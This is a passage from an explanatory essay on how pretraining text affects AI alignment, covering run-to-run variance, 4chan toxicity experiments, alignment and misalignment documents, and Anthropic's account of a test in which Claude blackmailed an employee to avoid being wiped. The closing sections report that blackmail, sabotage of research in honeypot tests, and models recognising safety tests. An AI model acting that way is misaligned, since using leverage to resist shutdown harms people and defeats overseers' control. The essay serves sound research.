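With a standard error of 7.1 points, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, misalignment documents raised misaligned choices on the article questions by 6 points, less than one standard error. That result is compatible with no effect and with an effect of nearly 20 points, so it is close to uninformative. The alignment documents lowered misaligned choices by 36 points, or five standard errors, which is too much to reasonably attribute to chance.

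The 5 points are only an assumption, and an experiment with one run per arm can't check it. However, the formula also shows how much runs could vary before each result stopped being significant. With one run per arm and plenty of prompts, that limit is the difference divided by 2.77:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Largest σᵣ at which it is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment documents and unfiltered, article questions | 6 | 2.2 |
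| Filtered and unfiltered, article questions | 14 | 5.1 |
| Filtered and unfiltered, textbook questions | 18 | 6.5 |
| Alignment documents and unfiltered, article questions | 36 | 13.0 |
| Alignment and misalignment documents, article questions | 42 | 15.2 |

The results for alignment documents would hold even if runs varied a great deal, but much less variation could explain the filtering result. The second set of questions adds less support than it seems to, because it tests the same two models. If the filtered run did well by chance, it probably did so on both sets.

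The number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ is about

n = 2[(1.96 + 0.84)σᵣ / Δ]²

For a σᵣ of 5 and a Δ of 6, this gives about 11 runs per arm, and slightly more if the experimenter must also estimate σᵣ from the same runs. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so 22 runs would take about 440,000 hours. At $35,000 a run, this single comparison would cost $770,000. Three runs per arm would cost $210,000, but could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

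### How much models vary between runs

Tice and colleagues report error bars that show the standard error across the eight versions of the prompt. These indicate how much one model's score depends on the wording and the order of the options, not how much it would change if the model were trained again. The team lacked the resources to train with several seeds and defended the single runs by citing recent work that suggests training is "surprisingly stable across seeds".

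*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across runs, except for two at the largest size whose prediction loss spiked during training. The models agreed much less on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar average accuracy can therefore answer many questions differently.

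These tests measure ability. Gender bias is closer to a disposition, and scores on tests of it varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' real biases are similar. They may well be right, but the variation would still affect any experiment that used the same tests with one run per arm.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, found a similar contrast in 25 copies of BERT. The models' accuracy at identifying whom a pronoun refers to was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. But their bias score, the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women and men in them, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds. Some of that range came from training an extra component for the pronoun task, but the pretraining seed contributed a lot.

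The most relevant evidence so far concerns refusal. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 corpora, with three runs per corpus. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each one failed to refuse harmful requests. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, and the corpus's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

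Estimating a corpus's average from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical spread between corpora. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error of a difference between two such models is 4.9 points, so a 6-point difference would be weak evidence here too. The 5 points assumed above for a single model is somewhat high compared with 3.44, but not unreasonable. But refusing requests is a different behaviour from choosing between two actions in a scenario, and Tice and colleagues' models were about seven times as large.

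Repeating only the later stages of training also gives varied results. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model to answer in a certain style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 or 0.66 points, depending on the seed. Retesting one of the models changed its score by only 0.013 points, so a very repeatable measurement can still give a misleading estimate of the effect.

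In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was one small model whose harmfulness after extra training ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. The extra training made models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for human-like errors of judgement and found that some seeds produced almost no bias on tests where others produced a lot. Averages over three seeds were more stable.

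The training method also affects how much trained models vary. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models towards a political party with several methods and three seeds. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers generally varied least. Methods that reward a model for answers it generates during training may add randomness, because each run produces different answers to learn from.

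Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen when researchers check for variation between seeds late. They were training models to reason in Greek, and when accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the corpus and built five more. Eventually they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, 3.4 points in each direction, did not reflect this variation. In all three runs, however, the models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the original model never did, and three runs were plenty to establish a change that large.

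Tice and colleagues have similar support for their largest effect. All four of their models trained with alignment documents, whatever the timing or filtering, chose the misaligned action less than 10% of the time on the article questions. These models differ in more than their seeds, and some share a pretraining run, but chance is unlikely to explain low scores in all four. The effect of filtering has much less support of this kind. The team also tested saved copies from various points in midtraining, which show how much a score fluctuates within a run but share too much of their training to show how it varies between runs.

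### Starting both arms from the same checkpoint

Starting both arms from a saved copy of a model (a checkpoint), as Nadkarni and colleagues propose, is cheaper and also reduces the role of chance. Both new models then inherit whatever was unusual about the original run, and most of it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of models that share a checkpoint, the standard error for n pairs is

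SE = √[2σᵣ²(1 − ρ) / n]

if there are enough prompts to ignore their contribution. With a correlation of 0.8, the calculation that called for 11 runs per arm calls for about three pairs. An experimenter with so few pairs would also need a wider margin of error, because three differences give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies.

Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 BERT models further on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so someone who compared one original model with an unrelated retrained one could easily have found no improvement. The score fell for most models when each was compared with its own retrained version, and the average drop of 0.16 was clearly significant.

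Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. These had slightly lower bias (by 0.06) than the models with extra training. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference) was 0.005 when they accounted only for variation between seeds. It rose to 0.13 when they also allowed for the test covering only 60 occupations, because even 25 runs per arm can't make up for a test with so few items.

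Giving two full training runs the same seed is a poor substitute for a shared checkpoint. Chang and colleagues repeated a run twice from its original seed, on different hardware, and then gave the resulting models the same safety training. The new models differed in which prompts they failed on nearly as much as models from other seeds did. Sharing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data made no detectable difference.

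Shared checkpoints have two drawbacks. If every pair starts from the same checkpoint, the result may hold only for that one, so the experimenter needs several checkpoints. The experimenter also can't use shared checkpoints, or document finetuning, to test the removal of text that the model has already trained on.

### When small models can stand in for large ones

Researchers can repeat pretraining itself when models are small, because each run takes little compute. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that training BERT takes over 500 GPU-hours. Their own small models need about 30 each, so 22 runs would take 660 GPU-hours. The same number of runs would take 440,000 GPU-hours for models like those of Tice and colleagues. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an older chip.

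To check whether the small models were a fair substitute, Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing bias-reduction methods to BERT and to two small-data models, and compared the changes in bias and ability. The changes in one small model had a correlation of 0.98 with BERT's, and those in the other had a correlation of 0.80. The first model had much less training than the second, which suggests that resemblance to the larger model has to be tested. The correlations are probably too high, because the statistical method finds the combination of bias and ability that agrees best, and the study compared only a few bias-reduction methods. BERT is also tiny by current standards.

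In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a setting in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained models on documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The documents changed the choices of models with 12 billion, 27 billion and about 110 billion parameters, but not those of a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose the team tried, up to 50 million tokens. An experimenter who had trained only the smallest model, with 11 seeds per arm, would have confidently but wrongly concluded that such documents have no effect.

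The size of the effect also differed between the larger models. For rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later task examples, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Small models are most useful when they already score above chance on the test. In *PolyPythias*, all five sizes scored at chance on the harder ability tests, so a change of corpus could hardly have lowered their scores. It also helps to train models of two or more sizes on several corpora and count how often pairs of corpora rank in the same order across sizes. If the order is stable, an experimenter can use small models to choose which comparisons are worth a few expensive runs with large models, but still has to use the large models to measure how big the effect is.

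### Writing the corpus more than once

Training with new seeds doesn't repeat every part of an experiment that involves chance. Kumar and colleagues trained three models per condition, all on the same documents. Some results were less stable across seeds than others. For example, the amounts the antisocial models gave varied considerably when the other player could not return any money. But a language model wrote each corpus only once, and a second attempt from the same instructions might have contained different examples, a different tone or a different picture of the assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that results depended on which model wrote the documents, which suggests that such differences could matter a lot.

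Suppose an experimenter writes k separate corpora for each condition and trains r models on each. If σ_c is the standard deviation of the effect of rewriting the corpus, then, again ignoring prompts,

SE = √[2(σ_c²/k + σᵣ²/(kr))]

For a fixed number of runs, kr, the error is smallest when every run has its own corpus. Suppose σ_c is 4 points, σᵣ is 5, and there is money for six runs per arm. Six runs on one corpus give a standard error of 6.4 points for a claim about that kind of text, while one run on each of six corpora gives 3.7. Writing documents usually costs far less than pretraining on them, so the second design is hardly more expensive. But it can't separate the two sources of variation, so an experimenter who wants to know why results differ would have to train at least two models on some of the corpora.

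## Toxic forum text and the effect of later training

A base model imitates its corpus, so a model trained on more toxic text is likely to be more toxic, and many developers filter out hostile text for that reason. But hardly anyone uses a base model. People talk to the assistant that post-training produces, and the corpus might also change how a model responds to post-training.

### Six doses of 4chan

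In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion, to a filtered collection of web pages. They trained models with about one billion parameters at doses from 0% to 25% 4chan text, in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds per dose. Every model got the same amount of clean text, so the total rose with the dose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

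The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to elicit abusive text. A toxicity classifier, which has the usual weaknesses of such classifiers, scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues repeated the test after several treatments. The simplest was to instruct the model, in the prompt, to use respectful language. They also tried activation steering, in which they found directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from toxicity while the model generated text. Finally, they tried two ordinary kinds of post-training, one using example conversations and the other, preference training, using pairs of better and worse answers.

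| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

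Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it, as one would expect. But it was the less toxic of the two after any of the treatments.

The steering results are partly misleading because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the 4chan model. Strong steering raised that model's average prediction penalty from 2.62 to 3.23, and the clean model's from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training is better evidence because it left the two models with nearly equal penalties.

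Adding more 4chan data reduced toxicity only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at a dose of 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Two runs per dose are too few to show whether 10% or 15% is best, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best dose. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on 4chan's share of the corpus or on the number of tokens. A 10% share is about two billion tokens in this corpus but could be a trillion in a commercial one.

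The experiment also lacks a negative control. 4chan text differs from filtered web pages by being informal conversation as well as toxic, and the 4chan models trained for longer. Perhaps text from any large forum would make a model easier to turn into a polite assistant. To find out, someone would have to train models with the same amount of text from a friendly forum in place of the 4chan text.

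### A clearer concept of toxicity

Li and colleagues think that reading toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later treatment can then suppress. A network has to represent far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept i as

Entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

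where each v is a direction of length one. A value of zero means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of one means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If toxicity is badly entangled with, say, informality, suppressing one also suppresses the other.

They first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and their entanglement dropped sharply as the researchers added more examples.

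For the language models, the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the activity of one small component. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. But the 4chan model had more components with very accurate probes, which matters because steering acts on just 30 components.

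This account explains why some 4chan helps, but not why more of it stops helping. The models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving with the dose, while toxicity under steering turned back up after 10%. One possible explanation is that

Final toxicity = B(d) × [1 − s(d)]

where B(d) is the base model's toxicity at dose d and s(d) is the share that treatment removes. If s rises quickly at first and then levels off while B keeps growing, the result is a curve with a minimum. On ToxiGen, preference training removed 6% of the clean model's toxicity and 45% of the toxicity of the model with 10% 4chan. But nobody has changed the representation directly while leaving the corpus alone, so it may only accompany whatever makes the toxicity easier to remove.

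### Evidence since the 4chan study

Sam and colleagues found partial support. With ordinary text generation, their base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and models whose training added harmful subjects partway through pretraining also did better after post-training. But the added text had been rewritten to include warnings and refusals, so a model may not need the raw abuse. The results also fit poorly with the idea that a clearer representation is enough. Probes separated safe from harmful text best in models trained on the rewritten text from the start, but with ordinary generation the safest models were generally those that got it later.

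*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues for the opposite policy, cleaning the corpus, because later methods can't completely suppress what a model has learned. Its method rewrites toxic passages while keeping their meaning. In GPT2-XL, an older model, this lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. Trhlik and colleagues likewise found less bias after deleting toxic sentences. Both results are consistent with the 4chan study, whose untreated models also became less toxic with cleaner text, so the disagreement is about what happens after further training.

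The best evidence that pretraining text can change a model's response to later training comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). They took a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model and trained six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages. Another got safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then had the same training on example conversations, including refusals.

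At that point the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Preference training for general helpfulness then made all of them refuse less, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by only 24. Using reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct answers) to teach both copies to calculate greatest common divisors had a similar side effect. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety copy's by 6, although they learned the arithmetic equally well. Tests run before this last stage would have suggested that the safety text had no effect.

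The protection is unlikely to come from imitating refusals, because another copy of the model was trained on discussions of how AI should behave, which contained more explicit refusal language, and got no consistent protection. But the safety text had to come last. When Lu and colleagues trained models on both safety text and filtered web text, the average loss was 21 points with the safety text last and 36 with it first. The protection also shrank from 9 points to about half a point when the same 500 million tokens followed four trillion tokens of other text instead of 49 billion. Abuse scattered thinly through a commercial corpus may therefore have no such effect.

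They repeated the later training with three seeds but produced each of the six copies only once, so their error bars leave out chance variation in pretraining. The result went in the same direction in a second model family. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, and the safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, so the safety text preserved the habit of refusing better than the ability to tell when to refuse.

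Knowledge can disappear and return in a similar way. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes models trained on answers to test questions early in an extra run of pretraining. The advantage this gave them on those tests could fade almost to zero after 25 billion tokens, but it reappeared after post-training on data that contained none of the answers.

### When extra misalignment text lowers misalignment

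A base-model effect can persist, shrink or change sign. Let B(d) be the base model's score at dose d, and P(d) the change that post-training makes to it. Then

Effect after post-training = [B(d) − B(0)] + [P(d) − P(0)]

If post-training changes every model's score by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the effect persists. If it brings all the models to about the same score, the effect disappears. If the exposure makes post-training work much better, the second bracket can be larger than the first, which reverses the sign of the effect.

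All of this happened in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. They trained base models on different text about AI, then gave every model the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and then preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The scores after post-training are for prompts that begin by identifying the model as an AI assistant, the closest match to the base-model test.

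| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training | Difference from unfiltered, before | Difference from unfiltered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | | |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | −13.8 | −9.6 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | +6.1 | −14.2 |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | +22.5 | +5.8 |
| Misalignment documents at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | +28.8 | +6.5 |
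| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | −35.5 | −28.6 |
| Alignment documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | −38.7 | −20.8 |
| Alignment documents at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | −43.8 | −26.6 |

The model whose training included misalignment documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model. It also did better on the textbook questions and with all four opening instructions that Tice and colleagues tried, but these are repeated tests of the same two models. By the calculation used earlier for single runs, a difference of 14 points is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 5 points.

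They suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. Post-training lowered the rates of the two models that read the misalignment documents late by 20 and 26 points, compared with 24 points for the model exposed throughout and only 4 for the unfiltered model. The late models stayed worse than the unfiltered model despite these large drops because they started from much higher rates. A high starting rate can't be the only reason for a large drop, because the model exposed throughout started just 6 points above the unfiltered one.

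Some of the unfiltered model's 41% could also come from the format of the test. This model, the baseline, was the most likely to pick an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50%.

The alignment documents kept most of their effect, but all three models trained on them became somewhat worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than AI power-seeking. Adding the documents at the end looked clearly best before post-training, but afterwards it had no advantage over adding them throughout. Post-training also removed most of the differences between models on personality questionnaires.

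OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of alignment documents, one on the same amount of misalignment documents, and one on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, mostly by reinforcement learning, and received no safety training.

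The three models still ranked in the expected order on the questions by Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the two models trained on either set of documents generally scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on misalignment documents did best on one benchmark about concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

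OpenAI mentions the 4chan study as a possible explanation, since training on text about failures of either kind could make it easier for a model to learn to avoid them. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising a safety test. The third model had no extra documents, so training it on neutral ones would have helped to separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of additional training.

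### Overriding 190 million tokens with 164 examples

In those studies, post-training mostly either did not address the bad behaviour or opposed it. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a small amount of post-training contradicts good behaviour that a model has read about. In their invented shipping world, the largest model trained on ordinary text and 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was always also the cheapest. When the charter and the cheapest option later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

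Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. Charter-following dropped to 13%. A developer who relied on interviews would not have noticed the change, because the model knew the rules as well and recited them as readily as before, and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

The drop from 90% to 13% overstates how much of the documents' effect the examples removed, because the examples also changed models that had never read the documents. The control models below trained on unrelated text instead:

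| Behaviour measured | Examples that contradict the documents | Model with documents | Control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the charter | None | 90% | 37% | 53 |
| Follows the charter | 2% | 13% | 5% | 8 |
| Maximises profit | None | 92% | 55% | 37 |
| Maximises profit | 2% | 46% | 9% | 37 |

The effect of the documents nearly disappeared for the charter but stayed at 37 points for profit, although the model's behaviour changed a great deal. About a tenth of the answers in the last row were unusable, and each figure comes from one trained model, so the exact match is probably luck. But the effect of documents about profit evidently withstood contradiction better than the effect of documents about rules. Adding more documents about the charter did not help much. A model trained on a billion tokens of them followed the charter 17% of the time after the same 164 examples.

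The large effect of these 164 examples is less surprising given that they were the only ones that favoured either motive. In the other 98%, both motives led to the same answer. Real post-training data probably contains more evidence in both directions. When Baines and colleagues had 10% of examples favour each motive and left the rest ambiguous, most of the benefit of the documents also disappeared.

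Another test used rules that appeared in the documents but never decided an answer in the later examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules, but far less than direct examples did (see the earlier figures for the two larger models). Part of this gain came from documents that worked through a case, since the gain shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions of dispatchers who obeyed the same rules. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, training on examples that used only some of the rules made models follow the remaining rules less often than before.

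Reinforcement learning gave the weakest results. Baines and colleagues grafted the effect of the documents onto a finished assistant, then rewarded it for correct answers to ambiguous cases. The charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points over a control, and both models usually chose profit. With ordinary examples instead, the study's text reports a gain of 34 points, but its full results table shows 40% against 20%. The control for these tests was also trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million. When allowed to reason in writing first, the model often went through the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

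Anthropic found that training on documents about a model's intended values still helped when the number of later training examples ranged from 1,250 to 80,000, but those examples taught aligned behaviour and did not contradict the documents.

### From minutes to months in media research

Media researchers also had to ask whether an effect outlasts the session in which they measure it. The general aggression model predicts a lasting change in personality, but most laboratory tests take place minutes after the film or game, so they can only detect a temporary state, such as arousal or hostile thoughts.

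In *How Long Do the Short-Term Violent Video Game Effects Last?* (2009), Barlett, Branch and colleagues found that hostile thoughts and feelings faded within about four minutes after play ended, and aggressive behaviour within about ten. In *Violent Video Games Cause an Increase in Aggression Long After the Game Has Been Turned Off* (2011), Brad Bushman and Bryan Gibson asked half of their students to keep thinking about the game they had played, then tested all of them a day later. Among men who had been asked to keep thinking about the game, those who had played a violent one gave louder and longer noise blasts than those who had played a non-violent one. There was no such difference among the other men or among women. An effect in only one subgroup needs replication, but the design is good because it varies what happens after the exposure as well as the exposure itself.

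Longer experiments are rare. In *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2019) had adults play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V for two months and found no lasting increase in aggression compared with people who played a life simulation game or no game. Surveys that follow children for years cover more time but lack random assignment.

A model has no arousal that could subside overnight, so the counterpart of a next-day test is a test after more training.

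Research on hate speech gives a closer parallel to the 4chan study. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to Hate Speech Increases Prejudice Through Desensitization*, combined two surveys with an experiment in Poland. In the surveys, people who were more often exposed to hate speech found it less offensive and were more prejudiced against its targets. In the experiment, participants randomly assigned to read hateful comments also became less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced, at least shortly afterwards.

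The Polish participants presumably still knew what an insult was and just minded it less, so their result need not conflict with the 4chan models becoming better at recognising toxic text. A probe measures whether a model's activity contains the information that a text is toxic. A model can have that information and still write abuse, as the untreated 4chan models did. The information reduces abuse only if later training makes use of it.

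### Varying dose and later training together

An experimenter who tests only base models, or only finished assistants, can't tell which of these things has happened. A better design trains models at several doses and puts each of them through several kinds of later training. The quantity to report, along with the separate effects, is the interaction:

Interaction = [Y(d, after) − Y(0, after)] − [Y(d, before) − Y(0, before)]

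This is the same as P(d) − P(0). For 10% 4chan and preference training, the ToxiGen scores give (27.5 − 38.9) − (49.5 − 41.4), or about −20 points. With training on example conversations instead, the result is about −10 points. The effect of 4chan data on the finished model therefore depends on which later training the developer uses.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine four scores. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, both before and after post-training, and the two scores of the same model have a correlation of ρ. With n pretraining runs per dose and enough prompts,

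SE = √[4σ²(1 − ρ) / n]

With one run per dose, a σ of 5 points and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error of the interaction is 7.1 points. Tice and colleagues' model with misalignment documents throughout has an interaction of −20 points, which would be nearly three standard errors from zero. If ρ were zero, it would be only two standard errors from zero.

Adding more kinds of later training takes little extra compute, since every base model can go through all of them. Preference training took Tice and colleagues five hours on six GPUs, or 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 for a complete run. The kinds used should include training unrelated to the behaviour, training that discourages it, and training with a few examples that encourage it. Repeating these stages with new seeds doesn't replace repeating pretraining.

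The doses should include zero, the naturally occurring share and at least two higher shares. If Li and colleagues had tested only 0% and 20% 4chan text, they would have measured ToxiGen scores of 39.3 and 38.2 after training on example conversations, and might have concluded that the dose hardly matters. They would have recommended filtering out the 4chan text if they had tested only 0% and 10% and skipped the later training.

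## Fiction about evil AI and the claim that it caused blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic publicly blamed one part of its training data for a well-known failure in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail during a 2025 test.

The test gives a model access to a fictional inbox. In one version, the model has instructions to serve American interests and the task of reading and answering emails. The emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the experimenters deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and models preferred ethical methods when these were available. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

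The measured rate depends on what counts as blackmail. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts responses to the scenario into six strategies, including professional appeals, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. It classifies a model that simply tells Kyle's spouse about the affair as a whistleblower, although the model's motive may be the same as in blackmail.

Anthropic wrote in a thread on X that it believed Claude had picked up the blackmail behaviour from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that, in the same thread, Anthropic said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

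The press made the claim narrower and more certain. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, changed "internet text" to fictional stories. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), was narrower still, and The Next Web (2026) wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". By November, Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026) was describing such fiction as scary bedtime stories for machines.

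The link to fiction appears in the research behind the thread, so journalists did not invent it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. But retellings tended to omit "believe" and "most likely", as the Surgeon General omitted "preliminary" when telling Congress about television violence.

Anthropic's explanation contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the blackmail came from pretraining and not from anything rewarded in post-training. The second, narrower claim is that text about AI was responsible, which would be false if the model had learned blackmail from crime novels. The third and narrowest is that fiction about evil AI was the cause, which would be false if the model had learned from essays warning that AI systems will resist shutdown. The thread on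 X made the second claim, since "internet text" covers essays as well as stories, while most headlines made the third.

### The evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*

The best evidence that pretraining mattered comes from a model with very little post-training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts and gave it the blackmail test. It blackmailed in about 65% of runs, so the behaviour doesn't seem to require a long course of reinforcement learning. The transcripts came from a production run of reinforcement learning and could have carried over some trait of the model that wrote them, but generic chat seems unlikely to pass on a tendency to blackmail.

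*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post for the public, also reports running a scaled-down version of the company's post-training on a smaller model. Misaligned behaviour decreased slightly and soon levelled off. This fits the statement that post-training was not making things worse, but the run concentrated on alignment data. Kutasov and colleagues had listed another possible cause, bad generalisation from the training that teaches skills. Rewarding a model for harmlessness doesn't test that explanation, because skills training rewards it for finishing difficult tasks.

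They concluded that safety training had left a gap. Almost all of it consisted of conversations without tools, while in the blackmail test the model has an inbox and can take actions. When they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the same harmful requests, models improved somewhat faster on honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, even though the added tools were never useful for the requests.

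Where safety training has gaps, Kutasov and colleagues think, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In this case it would treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as an AI in such a story would. As evidence, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. (IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* described this as a result about blackmail.)

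The comparison suggests that post-training had attached good behaviour partly to the name Claude. It is much weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because a model playing "Alex" might draw on stories about rogue machines or on stories about people called Alex. Comparing names typical of fictional computers with names typical of office workers would be more informative.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations of AI directly. They had a language model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by generic chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypot tests than a model trained on the transcripts alone.

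A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate fell as the amount of text grew and was still falling at 350 million tokens, although the smaller collections also differed somewhat in content. In another comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which characters handle difficult conversations calmly and set healthy boundaries. This reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. They don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

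They could not have learned this from their baseline, which had no extra documents. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used a better control on much smaller models. They generated one corpus of advice and stories from Claude's constitution and another from a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. The handbook corpus made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers, while the constitution corpus made them harder to trick. In a test similar to the blackmail scenario, the constitution corpus almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. The values in the text evidently mattered, not just the extra training.

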